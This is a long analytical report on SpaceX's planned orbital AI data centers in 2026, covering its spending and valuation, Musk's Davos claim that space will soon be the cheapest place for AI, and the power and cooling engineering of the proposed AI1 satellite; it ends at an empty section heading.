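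SpaceX does not report orbital data centers as a separate business. The AI segment includes Grok, X and the data centers on the ground, and it could also include early work on data-center satellites. Starship belongs to the space segment and Starlink to the connectivity segment. Outsiders therefore cannot calculate how much SpaceX has spent on orbital computing.

In the first quarter of 2026, SpaceX spent $930 million on Starship research and development and another $1.05 billion on capital projects in its space segment. Even if all of this counted as preparation for orbital data centers, the total would be about $2 billion, roughly a quarter of the AI segment's capital spending. This comparison is rough because it includes spending on Starship's other uses and leaves out any satellite work within the AI segment.

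Judging from the accounts, nearly all of the AI capital spending so far has probably gone to ordinary data centers, and only a small part to that satellite work. SpaceX did not expect to launch its first data-center satellites until 2028, while it was rapidly adding chips on the ground and earning billions of dollars by renting them out.

The IPO proceeds may run out before large-scale spending in orbit begins. At the third quarter's rate, SpaceX's capital spending would match the full $74.4 billion raised in less than a year. Income from its businesses will cover part of that spending, so the cash should last longer. But SpaceX will probably need substantial new funding to build a large satellite constellation while continuing to expand on the ground.

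Analysts already expect SpaceX to borrow heavily. Gerut cited forecasts from Melissa Otto of S&P Global that annual capital spending will rise from about $70 billion in 2026 to $197.4 billion in 2028, and that debt will grow from $50.7 billion in 2025 to $350 billion in 2029. The $50.7 billion figure is probably a mistake, since it matches SpaceX's total liabilities at the end of 2025, which include more than borrowing.

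SpaceX invested income from launches and money from shareholders in Starlink, which is now profitable. Profits from data centers on the ground could eventually pay for satellites in the same way. However, SpaceX needed only a little over $9 billion from shareholders to develop its launch and Starlink businesses over more than two decades. It now spends about twice that amount on capital projects in a single quarter.

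### Disagreement about SpaceX's value

Morningstar, an investment research firm, valued SpaceX at $780 billion, or about 44% of its valuation at the IPO price. PitchBook (2026), which Morningstar owns, had published a cautious forecast soon after the merger. It expected SpaceX to have $150 billion in revenue in 2040, almost ten times its estimate for 2025, and $95 billion in earnings before interest, taxes and certain accounting charges.

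PitchBook made this forecast before SpaceX had published its accounts or signed its leases with Anthropic and Google. A year of revenue at the third-quarter rate would total about $58 billion, more than a third of the 2040 forecast. The forecast now looks too low unless the leases end early or the price of computing capacity falls sharply.

Musk is far more optimistic. In August he said that heavy investment in AI would allow SpaceX to reach $1 trillion in annual revenue in 2030, a year earlier than he had expected, according to Fortune (2026). To get there from the third-quarter rate, revenue would have to double roughly every year for four years. According to the same article, some investors worried that he had oversold the prospects for space travel and Grok.

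A less extreme argument for the shares is that SpaceX has been growing faster than analysts expected. Its second-quarter revenue was 14.6% above their average forecast, according to *SpaceX postQ* (Patra and Kapadia, 2026). The results led analysts to raise their earnings forecasts sharply and their capital spending forecasts as well. Before the results, they had expected capital spending of $48.7 billion for the whole year, and SpaceX had spent nearly that much by the end of September.

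SpaceX shares reached $211 within days of the IPO but had lost about half of that value by early August, when Fortune (2026) reported widespread anxiety about spending on AI. They were then well below the $135 IPO price and close to the merger price. By October 20 they had recovered to about $146, judging by the value Gerut gave for Musk's promise of one share to every child in America.

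## Musk's Davos claim that space will be the cheapest place for AI

On January 22, 2026, a week before Reuters reported the merger talks, Musk spoke at the World Economic Forum in Davos. Larry Fink, who runs the investment company BlackRock and was the Forum's interim co-chair, interviewed him. Fink asked whether solar power from space could be sent back to Earth or would run AI data centers in space. Musk called data centers in space a "no-brainer" and said that space would be the lowest-cost place to put AI "within two years, maybe three, three at the latest".

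This wording comes from the World Economic Forum's published transcript. Rev's separate transcript, *Musk Speaks at WEF* (2026), has the same words with different punctuation, in an answer that begins 26 minutes into the session.

Several outlets changed the quotation. The Next Web's *SpaceX’s IPO filing says its orbital data centres may never work* dropped a word to make it "within two years, maybe three at the latest", which hardly affects the meaning. pv magazine's *Musk at WEF* printed "within two to three years", turning a two-year estimate with some allowance for delay into a range. *Elon Musk at Davos 2026* (Akram, 2026), on the Forum's own website, said that orbital data centers could become "economically viable within a few years", which is a much weaker claim because a business can be viable without being the cheapest. The Next Web also reported two remarks from a podcast two weeks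 later as if Musk had made them at Davos, including a forecast that orbit would overtake Earth in AI capacity within five years.

### The argument and its gaps

Musk gave his reasons at different points in the conversation. Put in order, they form this argument:

1. Electricity limits AI on Earth, because chip production is growing exponentially while the power supply outside China grows slowly.
2. A solar panel produces five times as much energy in orbit as on the ground.
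3. Cooling is easy in orbit because space is cold and a radiator can face away from the Sun.
4. A fully reusable Starship will cut the cost of reaching orbit by a factor of 100, to less than $100 a pound (about $220 a kilogram).
5. Therefore, orbit will be the cheapest place for AI within two or three years.

The solar premise is mostly physics, although the exact ratio depends on the orbit and the ground site. The cooling premise starts from the physical fact that deep space is very cold, but the size and weight of the radiators are engineering questions. The launch premise is a forecast about engineering and business, since a reusable rocket saves money only if it flies often and needs little repair.

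The electricity premise is a forecast about construction and government policy, and Musk gave reasons to doubt that the limit is permanent. He told Fink that solar panels covering an area 100 miles by 100 miles could power the entire United States, and he blamed high tariffs for making solar power expensive there. SpaceX and Tesla were each working toward making 100 gigawatts of solar panels a year in the US, which he expected to take about three years. If they succeed, a large new supply of panels will be available for use on the ground at about the time he predicted orbit would become the cheapest place for AI. He also made an exception for China, estimating that the solar panels it installs in a single year could provide about 250 gigawatts of steady power when paired with batteries. For orbit to be the cheapest place for AI, it would have to cost less than China as well.

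Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion does not follow. Musk left out how long chips would last without repairs, the cost of moving data between satellites and to the ground, and the price of the satellites themselves, which could stay high even if launches became cheap.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel raised some of these problems in *In 36 months, the cheapest place to put AI will be space*, an interview that he and John Collison, a co-founder of the payments company Stripe, conducted and that was published on February 5. Patel began by pointing out that energy accounts for only 10–15% of the total cost of owning a data center, and that most of the rest is chips. If a data center costs $100 million over its lifetime, including $15 million for energy, free energy in orbit would save $15 million. To break even, the satellites, launches and any loss of chip life could together cost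 at most $15 million more than a building on the ground.

Musk replied that "the availability of energy is the issue" and did not dispute Patel's percentage. A shortage of electricity can stop a company from building on the ground, but it does not reduce the cost of building in orbit. Musk also argued that solar power would be ten times cheaper in space, because the panels would produce more and would not need batteries for the night. But by Patel's figures, this would reduce only the smaller part of the total cost.

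On repairs, Musk said that faulty chips tend to fail early, so SpaceX could run them on the ground first and launch the ones that survived. This is a sensible precaution, but he gave no failure rate for chips that had passed the test. Patel then asked how SpaceX would handle laser links and radiation, and why solving those problems would be easier than building more gas turbines on Earth. Musk answered only the part about turbines, which he said were sold out through 2030.

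### What "lowest cost" could mean

In the same interview, Musk switched between the price of solar power, the cost of generating tokens (the pieces of text a language model reads and writes) and the difficulty of expanding on the ground. Orbit could be cheapest in one of these senses but not the others.

One possible measure is the cost per watt installed, which is the price of building a data center divided by the power it can supply to its chips. In orbit, the price includes the satellites and their launch. On the ground, it includes the building, the cooling equipment and the power supply. Musk would be right by this measure if, by January 2029, SpaceX could put working satellites in orbit for less per watt than it costs to build a new data center on the ground with equivalent chips. Outsiders could check this only if SpaceX published its costs for orbital computing.

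Some of the savings Musk expects would lower costs on the ground as well as in orbit, so they would not help orbit in this comparison. On SpaceX's August 4 earnings call, he described a simplified Nvidia computer for Starmind, the company's planned constellation of data-center satellites (SpaceX, 2026). He said it would cost less than the standard version, and that SpaceX would therefore use it on the ground too.

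The **cost per unit of computation delivered** also depends on how long the equipment lasts and how much useful work it does. If two data centers cost the same to build and run, but one works for five years and the other for four, each unit of computation costs 25% more in the second. To test this version, a customer could run the same AI task in orbit and on the ground, at the same speed and reliability, and compare the prices. The orbital price would have to cover all of SpaceX's costs, because the company could otherwise subsidize it with Starlink's profits. Early breakdowns could quickly prove this version wrong, but proving it right would take longer, since satellites launched in late 2027 would be less than two years old at the final deadline and their full working life would still be unknown.

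Musk's argument about electricity best supports a claim about **the next data center when the grid is full**. The alternative to orbit is then whatever a developer can get, such as a private gas plant, a solar farm with batteries, a site abroad or a place in a long queue for a grid connection. Orbit could be the best choice even at a higher price per watt, because chips earn nothing while they wait for power. Good evidence for this claim would be companies with no ties to Musk paying the full cost of orbital computing after comparing it with offers on the ground. The claim is wrong if developers can still find power on the ground for less.

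SpaceX still expects to find that power on the ground. Johnsen, its finance chief, told a Goldman Sachs conference in September that the company aimed to have 5–10 gigawatts of ground-based data centers by 2027, according to *SpaceX Just Revealed That Orbital Data Centers Will Be Here Sooner Than You Think* (Griessel, 2026). That is several times its June 2026 capacity of 1.4 gigawatts, and the target date falls just before the earliest date in Musk's forecast.

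Musk's estimate of when power on Earth will run short is based on a much larger AI industry than today's. In November he said AI would need to move to space to grow by a terawatt a year, or perhaps even by 200 gigawatts a year. Patel had put the world's AI capacity at 20–25 gigawatts in February. A shortage that begins when the industry is adding at least eight times that much each year could eventually justify orbital data centers, but it is weak support for a deadline of 2028 or 2029.

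### Later versions of the forecast

The Davos forecast falls due between January 22, 2028 and January 22, 2029. Musk has since made several related forecasts.

| Date in 2026 | What Musk predicted | When it falls due |
|---|---|---|
| January 22 | Space will be the lowest-cost place for AI within two years, three at the latest | January 2028 to January 2029 |
| February 5 | Space will be the "most economically compelling" place for AI in 30 to 36 months | August 2028 to February 2029 |
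| February 5 | SpaceX will launch more AI capacity each year than the total on Earth | February 2031 |
| August 24 | The first launch will be in the fourth quarter of 2027, with "significant scale" in 2028 | End of 2027 and end of 2028 |
| November 6 | The first launches will probably be in the third quarter of 2027, with very large volume in 2029 | September 2027 and end of 2029 |
| November 6 | AI will cost much less in space once launches are cheap | No date |

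In February, Musk gave a timeline of "36 months, but probably closer to 30 months". His final deadline moved by only two weeks, but the date he thought most likely slipped by about half a year, from January to August 2028.

*Musk predicts more AI capacity will be in orbit than on earth* (Ma, 2026) reported that the five-year forecast would take about 10,000 launches a year, compared with SpaceX's record of 165 orbital launches in 2025. That estimate is too low. In the interview, Patel estimated that launching 100 gigawatts would take 10,000 launches, and Musk agreed, but Musk expected SpaceX to launch "a few hundred gigawatts" a year. At the same ratio, 300 gigawatts would take 30,000 launches a year, or more than three an hour.

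By the autumn, Musk was giving earlier dates for the first satellites than SpaceX had given investors. *Musk Says Nvidia Data Centers Hit Orbit in 2027* (Ehsan, 2026) contrasts his August post with the 2028 date in the prospectus. *Elon Musk touts data centers in space at Baron Investment Conference* (Rogers, 2026) reports that he brought the date forward again on November 6, in an interview at a conference held by the investment firm Baron Capital, but said he was "just guessing". He also said that two satellites already in orbit, one with an Nvidia chip and one with Google chips, were "working fine". These satellites are evidence that AI chips can run in space, but not that they can do so cheaply.

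Musk's claim about cost became less definite as the launch dates became more ambitious. He told the Baron audience that AI would be dramatically cheaper in space "once you have a low cost per ascent to orbit", and Griessel quoted a similar remark. This version is easier to defend than the Davos claim because it has no deadline. If launches are still expensive in 2029, Musk can say the condition has not yet been met. But it does little to help a company decide where to put a data center in 2028.

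His latest schedule also makes the two-year version of the Davos forecast very unlikely. If the first satellites go up between July and September 2027, SpaceX will have about four to seven months to make them cheaper than data centers on the ground by January 2028. Musk expects launches to "start off slow" during that time. The three-year version moves the deadline to January 2029, but most of the growth he describes would come later that year.

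### Musk's record

SpaceX has often achieved what Musk predicted, but years late. In April 2011 he announced the Falcon Heavy rocket, with a first flight expected in about two years. It first flew in February 2018. In September 2017 he told a space conference in Adelaide that he aimed to land cargo ships on Mars in 2022 and people in 2024, dates he called aspirational. Neither landing has happened. In September 2019 he said Starship might reach orbit within six months. On the August 2026 earnings call, Shotwell, SpaceX's president, still listed reaching orbit among the rocket's near-term goals.

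Musk has also missed a shorter deadline for a step the orbital plan depends on. In early August, Fortune reported that he expected SpaceX to try to catch both the Starship booster and the spacecraft at the end of that month. Full reuse depends on recovering the spacecraft, the upper stage. As of November 6, SpaceX had not yet tried to catch it.

The best evidence in Musk's favor is Falcon 9. Many people in the launch industry once doubted that reusing boosters would pay, and SpaceX now does it routinely. PitchBook's *SpaceX Initiation Report* (2026) estimated that the company had reflown boosters 529 times and cut launch costs by as much as 65%. But a 65% cut reduces the cost to about a third, and Musk's forecast for Starship requires reducing it to a hundredth. Johnsen was more cautious on the August call, saying the aim was for Starship to cut launch costs tenfold compared with Falcon 9.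 Musk did not name a starting point for his hundredfold cut, so the two figures may not be comparable. Still, the difference fits what The Next Web's *Elon Musk said SpaceX will hit $1trn in revenue by 2030* called a "familiar pattern", in which his executives walk back his larger claims.

This record is a good reason to expect delays, but it is less useful for judging whether orbit will ever be cheapest. Falcon Heavy was still a powerful rocket when it arrived about five years late. A cost advantage may disappear during a similar delay, because power stations, solar panels and batteries on the ground could become cheaper or easier to get. They could also become scarcer, which would strengthen Musk's case.

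Some of Musk's forecasts can be checked before the Davos deadline. In August 2026 he said that SpaceX could be launching Starship at least once a day "probably a year from now", according to Fortune (2026). That would be around August 2027, about the same time as the first Starmind launches. If Starship is still flying only occasionally by then, SpaceX will have little chance of making orbit the cheapest place for AI by January 2029.

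## The proposed satellites and their solar power

The first Starmind launches are supposed to carry AI1, a satellite built around a single rack of AI chips. SpaceX presented the design in a video on June 8, 2026, four days before its shares began trading. Musk called it "a draft version of Version One". As of early December, SpaceX had not launched an AI1 or a prototype of one.

### The AI1 design

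AI1 would unfold in orbit to 70 m wide and 20 m high. It would be slightly wider than a Boeing 747-8, according to Tech Times' *SpaceX AI1 Orbital Data Center Bets on Space Power and Cooling* (2026). Two large solar arrays on either side of the computer make up most of the width. The satellite would fly about 600 km up and send its results to the ground by laser through Starlink.

SpaceX's *STARMIND* page lists the power of AI1's computers as 120 kilowatts on average and 150 at peak. Some reports give the average and others the peak. Chips draw more power during some tasks than others, and Ian Dahl, SpaceX's director of satellite engineering, said the average came from experience with xAI's computers. SpaceX would need about 11,700 of these satellites, at 120 kilowatts each, to match the 1.4 gigawatts it had on the ground in June. It had about 10,200 working Starlink satellites at the time.

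The solar array is also rated at 150 kilowatts, according to *SpaceX's First-Ever Orbital Data Center Is Coming With A Powerful Payload* (Kenney, 2026). This leaves 30 kilowatts for the rest of the satellite when the chips run at average power, and none when they run at peak power. A battery would have to cover the peaks, or the software would have to keep them short. SpaceX's specifications do not list a battery.

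In June, Musk compared the computer to one Nvidia GB300 rack, which uses 140 kilowatts, according to TechSpot (2026). In August he described it as "essentially an optimized Vera Rubin NVL72 computer", a newer Nvidia design. SpaceX says the satellite can take chips from any manufacturer, and it plans to make its own at Terafab, a factory project it shares with Tesla. This flexibility is useful while chips are scarce, but each AI1 would presumably keep its original chips for life, since Musk told analysts in August that satellites "do not need servicing".

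SpaceX has published AI1's power-to-mass ratio, 70 kilowatts per ton, but not its mass. The satellite would weigh about 2.1 tons if the ratio refers to peak power, or 1.7 tons if it refers to average power. SiliconANGLE (2026) put the weight of a Starlink V3, SpaceX's newest internet satellite, at about two tons. The ratio for this first design is 30% below the 100 kilowatts per ton that Musk assumed for his long-term plan in the merger memo.

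### The schedule and what has flown

As of June, SpaceX planned to launch two AI1 prototypes in early 2027 and a commercial constellation later. In November, Musk estimated that the first launches would be in the third quarter of 2027, so either the prototypes have been delayed by about six months or he was counting only the production satellites.

SpaceX is building a factory called Gigasat in Bastrop, Texas, to make the satellites and their solar cells. The company hopes to start making and deploying thousands of satellites "as soon as late 2027". If Musk's November date holds, the first satellites will probably have to come from a smaller production line.

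The publicly described design changed little during the autumn, apart from the newer chips. When the FCC authorized the constellation in November, *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation* (Szondy, 2026) gave the satellites' size as 70–75 m, close to the June figure.

Some of AI1's technology has flown on other satellites. Musk said that much of AI1 comes from Starlink V3 and that AI1 is "much simpler" because it does not need Starlink's complex antennas. On a Starship test flight before the August earnings call, SpaceX connected a group of V3 satellites through all their laser links. An October article in *SpaceX Q3 2026* (Boucher, 2026) includes a photograph taken from a V3 satellite just after Starship released it.

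These flights are good evidence that the lasers work, but much weaker evidence for the parts that would make AI1 a data center: a 150-kilowatt solar array, a large liquid-filled radiator and a full rack of AI chips. The two satellites with AI chips that Musk mentioned in November are not AI1s either.

### From sunlight to chip

Above the atmosphere, about 1,361 watts of sunlight fall on each square meter that directly faces the Sun. At 22% efficiency, which is reasonable for good silicon cells, one square meter of solar cells produces about 299 watts of electricity.

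Electronics then adjust the voltage to get the most power from the panel and feed the electricity into the satellite's main circuit. *Orbital Data Centers* (Turyshev, 2026), a study from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, puts the efficiency of this stage at 88–95%. At an efficiency near the middle of that range, 274 watts are left. Some of this is lost in converters that lower the voltage for the chips, and some runs the cooling pumps, lasers and steering. If these losses and other uses add 10% to the power the chips need, about 250 watts reach the chips.

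Musk's planning figure is also 250 watts per square meter. Kenney describes this as the array's output before the later losses. If so, SpaceX assumes the array converts only 18% of the sunlight, which leaves some allowance for gaps between cells, heat or aging.

When the satellite is in the Earth's shadow, a battery supplies its power. The panels need to be larger as a result, because in sunlight they must run the computer and recharge the battery at the same time. Turyshev estimates that the battery returns only 85–95% of the energy put into it. How much this matters depends almost entirely on the orbit.

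### Dawn–dusk orbits and the Earth's shadow

A dawn–dusk orbit passes over the parts of the Earth where the Sun is rising or setting. Seen from the Sun, the orbit is a ring around the edge of the planet, so the satellite stays out of the Earth's shadow.

A sun-synchronous orbit keeps facing the Sun throughout the year, which an ordinary orbit does not. The Earth is slightly wider at the equator, and the gravity of this bulge slowly turns the plane of an orbit. At 600 km, an orbit tilted about 98 degrees to the equator turns by almost one degree a day, the rate needed to keep following the Sun as the Earth moves around it.

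The time in shadow depends on the angle between the Sun's direction and the plane of the orbit, which engineers call beta (β). If β is zero, the satellite crosses the middle of the shadow on every orbit. If β is 90 degrees, the orbit faces the Sun directly. For a circular orbit of radius *r* around a planet of radius *R*, the satellite avoids the shadow completely when

sin β ≥ *R* / *r*

and otherwise the fraction of each orbit in shadow is

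arccos( √(1 − (*R*/*r*)²) / cos β ) / 180°

At 600 km, *R*/*r* is 6,378/6,978, or 0.914, so the satellite needs a β of at least 66 degrees to stay in sunlight. A dawn–dusk orbit meets this condition for about nine months of the year. But around one solstice, the 23.4-degree tilt of the Earth's axis and the orbit's 8-degree tilt away from the poles add up, and β falls to about 59 degrees. The satellite then spends up to 21 minutes of each 97-minute orbit in shadow.

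This comes to about 4% of the year, so SpaceX's description of AI1's solar power as "continuous" is nearly accurate at 600 km. SpaceX could slow the chips during those passes and lose about 4% of the year's computing. Keeping the chips at full power would take about 41 kilowatt-hours from a battery on the longest passes.

SpaceX's plan also includes orbits tilted 30 degrees to the equator. In these orbits, β can never exceed 53.4 degrees, the sum of the orbit's tilt and the Earth's. A satellite at 600 km needs a β of 66 degrees to stay in sunlight, so it would enter the Earth's shadow on every orbit, about 15 times a day, for 25–35 minutes each time. A satellite at 1,000 km would still enter the shadow, because it would need a β of about 60 degrees to avoid it.

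An AI1 in such an orbit would be in the dark about 35% of the time. Running the chips through a 35-minute shadow would take 70 kilowatt-hours. The battery would weigh about 875 kg, roughly 40% of AI1's implied mass, assuming middling values from Turyshev's ranges: 200 watt-hours per kilogram, half the charge used each time, and 80% of the capacity left at the end of the satellite's life. The array would also have to produce up to 64% more power in sunlight to recharge the battery. SpaceX could avoid most of this extra weight by letting the chips idle in the dark, but the expensive chips would then sit unused about a third of the time.

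### Where the fivefold figure comes from

Musk's fivefold figure from Davos is about right for a fairly sunny site.

On the ground, a panel facing the Sun at noon on a clear day receives about 1,000 watts per square meter. Night, clouds and low sun reduce the average over a year. A typical capacity factor (average output as a percentage of the rated maximum) at a good site is 25%, equivalent to an average of 250 watts per square meter. In orbit, a panel in sunlight 99% of the time receives an average of about 1,347 watts per square meter, or 5.4 times as much. With sunlight 96% of the time, as calculated above for 600 km, the ratio is 5.2.

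The result changes a great deal with the site and the orbit:

| Ground site | Capacity factor | Advantage of a dawn–dusk orbit | Advantage of a 30-degree orbit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very cloudy | 10% | 13.1 times | 8.8 times |
| Moderately cloudy | 15% | 8.7 times | 5.9 times |
| Sunny | 25% | 5.2 times | 3.5 times |
| Desert, with panels that follow the Sun | 30% | 4.4 times | 2.9 times |

A company that builds its own solar farm usually chooses a sunny site, so the last two rows are the fairest comparison. Orbit's advantage in electricity is also slightly smaller than its advantage in sunlight, because more of the light in space is ultraviolet and infrared, which silicon cells convert poorly.

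The calculation covers energy per panel and leaves out prices. A developer on the ground can make up the difference with batteries for the night and five times as many panels. Orbit saves money on power only if one panel in space, including its launch, costs less than five panels on the ground and their batteries.

### How much panel AI1 needs

At 22% efficiency, solar panels would produce 299 watts per square meter, so AI1 would need about 400 square meters of panel to supply 120 kilowatts. This is the minimum for a new satellite with no losses. Solar cells lose output over the years, mainly because of radiation, and Turyshev estimates that 75–95% of the original output remains at the end of a satellite's life.

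| Allowance added | Panel area for 120 kilowatts |
|---|---|
| None (22% efficient cells in full sunlight) | 400 m² |
| Conversion losses of 8.5% between panel and main circuit | 440 m² |
| 10% more power for final conversion, pumps, lasers and steering | 480 m² |
| Aging to 85% of the original output | 570 m² |

SpaceX's figures imply a similar size. An array that produces 150 kilowatts at 250 watts per square meter covers 600 square meters. This would fit within AI1's published dimensions of 70 by 20 meters, a rectangle of 1,400 square meters. Turyshev's example of a one-megawatt data center, scaled down to 120 kilowatts, needs more, about 680 square meters, partly because it includes power for recharging batteries.

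If 150 kilowatts is the array's output when new, conversion losses and aging to 85% of that output would leave about 117 kilowatts. That is slightly less than the computers use on average, with nothing left for the pumps. SpaceX may already have allowed for aging in its figure. If it hasn't, an old AI1 will have to run its chips more slowly than a new one.

### Power per kilogram

Six hundred square meters is larger than a basketball court, but a panel's mass matters more in orbit than its area because heavier panels cost more to launch. The most useful measure of an orbital solar array is therefore watts per kilogram, with the frame, hinges and wiring included in the mass.

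Suppose one solar array is 30% efficient and weighs 4 kg per square meter, while another is 20% efficient and weighs 1.5 kg per square meter. To produce 150 kilowatts, the first needs about 370 square meters and weighs 1,470 kg, while the second needs 550 square meters and weighs 830 kg. The second is better for launch because it saves more than 600 kg, though the first would be better where space is limited, as on a crowded roof. But a very large, light array is harder to fold for launch and hold steady, and it experiences more drag from the thin air at 600 km.

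AI1's low mass is much more ambitious than its panel area. Turyshev cites a survey in which spacecraft arrays produced 30–165 watts per kilogram. A 150-kilowatt array would weigh 5 tons at the bottom of that range, more than twice as much as the entire satellite. At the top it would weigh about 0.9 tons, leaving about 1.2 tons for the computer, radiator, battery, lasers, thrusters and frame.

Turyshev estimates that a complete satellite would weigh 34–59 kg for each kilowatt delivered to its computers, or 4.1–7.1 tons for 120 kilowatts. At 2.1 tons, AI1 would weigh about half the lower figure. SpaceX might achieve this, because it has built thousands of satellites and Turyshev's ranges rely partly on older hardware designed for other purposes. Musk's simplified version of the Nvidia rack could also save weight. But if AI1 weighs 4.1 tons, a rocket limited by weight could carry only about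 half as much computing power per launch.

The prototypes should provide much better evidence. SpaceX will know their mass before launch and can measure the output of their panels soon after they unfold. It will take years to learn how quickly the panels age.

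## Getting rid of heat

AI1's computers would use an average of 120 kilowatts and give off about as much heat as 120 small room heaters. If the satellite sheds less heat than that, the chips keep getting hotter until they slow down or fail.

### Why cold space is a poor coolant

On the ground, fans and pumps push air or water past hot equipment. The molecules pick up energy from the hot surface and carry it away, and cooler ones take their place. In orbit there are almost no molecules to do this. *Data centers in space make no sense to me* (2026), a post on the physics blog nanoscale views, compares the vacuum of space to a vacuum flask, which keeps coffee hot because heat cannot easily cross the empty gap in its wall.

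A satellite can still lose heat as infrared light, which every warm object gives off. Its radiator is a large panel that does this well. Deep space is about 3 degrees above absolute zero, so the radiator absorbs almost no radiation from it, but space does not draw heat out of a chip as cold air would. Ariel Ekblaw, a co-founder of Rendezvous Robotics, said in Axios' *How data centers in space could become a reality* (2026) that space is "not cold in the way that the common conception thinks it is".

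### The size of the radiator

The Stefan–Boltzmann law gives the power that a surface radiates:

*P* = *εσAT*⁴

- *P* is the power in watts.
- *ε* (emissivity) compares the surface with a perfect emitter, on a scale from 0 to 1. Good radiator coatings reach about 0.9.
- *σ* is the Stefan–Boltzmann constant, 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ watts per square meter per kelvin to the fourth power.
- *A* is the area of the radiating surface in square meters.
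- *T* is its temperature in kelvins, which is the Celsius temperature plus 273.

At 60°C, or 333 kelvins, a surface with an emissivity of 0.9 radiates about 628 watts per square meter. A flat panel radiates from both faces, so each square meter of panel sheds 1,255 watts, and shedding 120 kilowatts requires about 96 square meters. At 20°C the same panel sheds only 752 watts per square meter, and the required area rises to about 160 square meters. Radiated heat increases with the fourth power of absolute temperature, so running the panel modestly hotter greatly reduces the area needed.

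These areas are too small, because the radiator also absorbs heat from the Earth, which gives off an average of about 240 watts of infrared per square meter. At an altitude of 600 km, the Earth fills about a quarter of the effective view from each face of an upright panel, and each face would absorb about 54 watts per square meter. *Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference via Integrated Solar, Compute, and Radiator Panels* (Gaalema, Indyk and Staley, 2026) uses a lower figure of 34 watts per square meter for one face at that altitude.

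Sunlight matters much more, but a satellite can avoid most of it by keeping the panel edge-on to the Sun. The table shows what happens if it doesn't, assuming a white coating that absorbs 20% of sunlight when new and 40% after aging.

| Heat absorbed from outside | Panel area at 60°C | Panel area at 20°C |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96 m² | 160 m² |
| Earth's infrared | 105 m² | 186 m² |
| Earth's infrared, and full sunlight on one face | 137 m² | 322 m² |
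| The same, with an aged coating | 199 m² | About 1,200 m² |

A warm radiator that stays edge-on to the Sun needs only about 10% more area than the simple formula gives. A pointing error of 5 degrees is also harmless, because a new coating would then absorb about 24 watts per square meter of panel. A cool radiator has a much smaller margin, and one that faced the Sun with an old coating would shed almost no heat. The table leaves out heat from the satellite's own solar panels and sunlight reflected from the Earth, which is weak over the line between day and night.

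### From the chip to the radiator

The heat starts in a few square centimeters of silicon and has to spread over a hundred square meters of radiator. In a liquid-cooled satellite, it passes into a cold plate, a metal block pressed against the chip with channels for coolant inside. A pump moves the warmed coolant through pipes to the radiator, where it gives up its heat, and then back to the chips. If the coolant is water and warms by 10°C in the cold plates, removing 120 kilowatts takes a flow of nearly 3 liters a second.

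Heat flows only from a hotter place to a cooler one, so the coolant must be much cooler than the chip, and the radiator cooler than the coolant. Gaalema and colleagues started from Nvidia's published conditions for its Rubin chip, which runs at roughly 85–90°C with coolant at 45°C. They estimated that coolant at 60°C would bring the chip almost to its limit of 105°C. The chip would run 14% slower and use 29% more energy per token than with coolant at 45°C. Coolant hotter than 60°C would force it to slow down sharply. They extrapolated these figures from a single operating point, so the exact penalties are uncertain, but the chip's temperature limit prevents a designer from shrinking the radiator simply by making it hotter.

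A leak or a failed pump can stop the coolant flow. The chips would then have to shut down almost at once, since no technician could refill the loop or replace the pump. A second loop with its own pump protects against either fault but adds weight.

Tiny grains of rock (micrometeoroids) and fragments of old spacecraft can puncture the radiator and cause leaks. Turyshev shows how the risk grows with area and time. For example, if each square meter had a hypothetical one-in-a-thousand chance of a puncture each year, a 110-square-meter radiator would have a 42% chance of at least one over five years. If all the coolant ran through a single loop, one puncture could end the satellite's working life. If valves divided the radiator into ten separate sections, it would lose about 5% of its area on average, and the satellite could carry on with slightly hotter or slower chips. But the valves, sensors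 and extra pipes add weight.

Part of a dense chip can overheat even when the radiator is large enough for the chip's total heat. In *Space-CIM*, Mugdho, Hasan and Wang (2026) simulated a 400-watt Nvidia A100-class processor with a radiator that could shed 200 watts. Even when the total stayed within 200 watts, the processor core and the memory beside it exceeded their safe temperatures. The clock speed had to fall by more than half. Much of that slowdown comes from pairing the chip with a radiator sized for half its rated power, which a sensible designer would avoid. The hot spots are more relevant to AI1, whose cold plates will have to draw heat from very small areas.

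### AI1's radiator

SpaceX lists a 110-square-meter liquid radiator that unfolds in orbit, with redundant pumped loops and shielding against micrometeoroids and debris, according to Notebookcheck's *SpaceX lists AI1 satellite cooling specs for Starmind data center in space*. In the June video, which Singju Post (2026) transcribed, Musk said the radiator would radiate heat from both sides, stay "knife edge to the sun" and shed about 1,400 watts per square meter. He called this "a very achievable goal".

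SpaceX has not published the radiator's temperature, but its other figures allow an estimate. At 1,400 watts per square meter, 110 square meters shed 154 kilowatts, slightly more than the computers' peak power. If the 1,400 watts is the total for both faces, the radiator must be at about 75°C, assuming an emissivity of 0.9 and the same infrared from Earth as above. If each face shed 1,400 watts, the radiator would have to be above 130°C, far too hot for the chips, so Musk almost certainly meant the total for both faces.

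At average power the radiator would be cooler. Adding 10% for pumps, power conversion and other equipment brings the heat to 132 kilowatts, which 110 square meters can shed at about 63°C. That is slightly above the coolant temperature at which Gaalema and colleagues expect Rubin chips to reach their limit. AI1 could therefore probably stay cool enough to work, but its chips may run more slowly than the same chips on the ground, especially at peak power. SpaceX could avoid this with a larger radiator. Keeping it at 45°C would take about 141 square meters, 31 more than planned. At Turyshev's 2–10 kg per square meter, the extra area would weigh about 60–310 kg.

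Based on the same range, the planned radiator would weigh 220–1,100 kg. Even a very light solar array would leave 1.2 tons for the rest of the satellite, and a radiator at the heavy end would use nearly all of that. SpaceX therefore needs a light radiator as well as a light solar array.

It has not named the coolant either. TechSpot considered ammonia more plausible than water. Ammonia freezes at about −78°C, so it would be less likely to freeze in the pipes if the chips stopped while the satellite was in the Earth's shadow.

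AI1's radiator design is ambitious compared with the International Space Station's. The station's main cooling system sheds roughly 70 kilowatts from 422 square meters of radiator, according to figures from the research firm SemiAnalysis quoted by Tom's Hardware. That is 166 watts per square meter, about an eighth of SpaceX's figure for AI1. Part of the difference is temperature, because the station's ammonia runs only a few degrees above freezing. By the Stefan–Boltzmann law, a radiator at 75°C gives off about two and a half times as much heat as one at 3°C. The rest must come from other factors, such as how much sunlight the panels absorb and how much spare capacity the station carries. The station is evidence that pumped radiators can work in orbit for many years, but not that one can be as hot, light and cheap as AI1 requires.

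### Judging the claims about cooling

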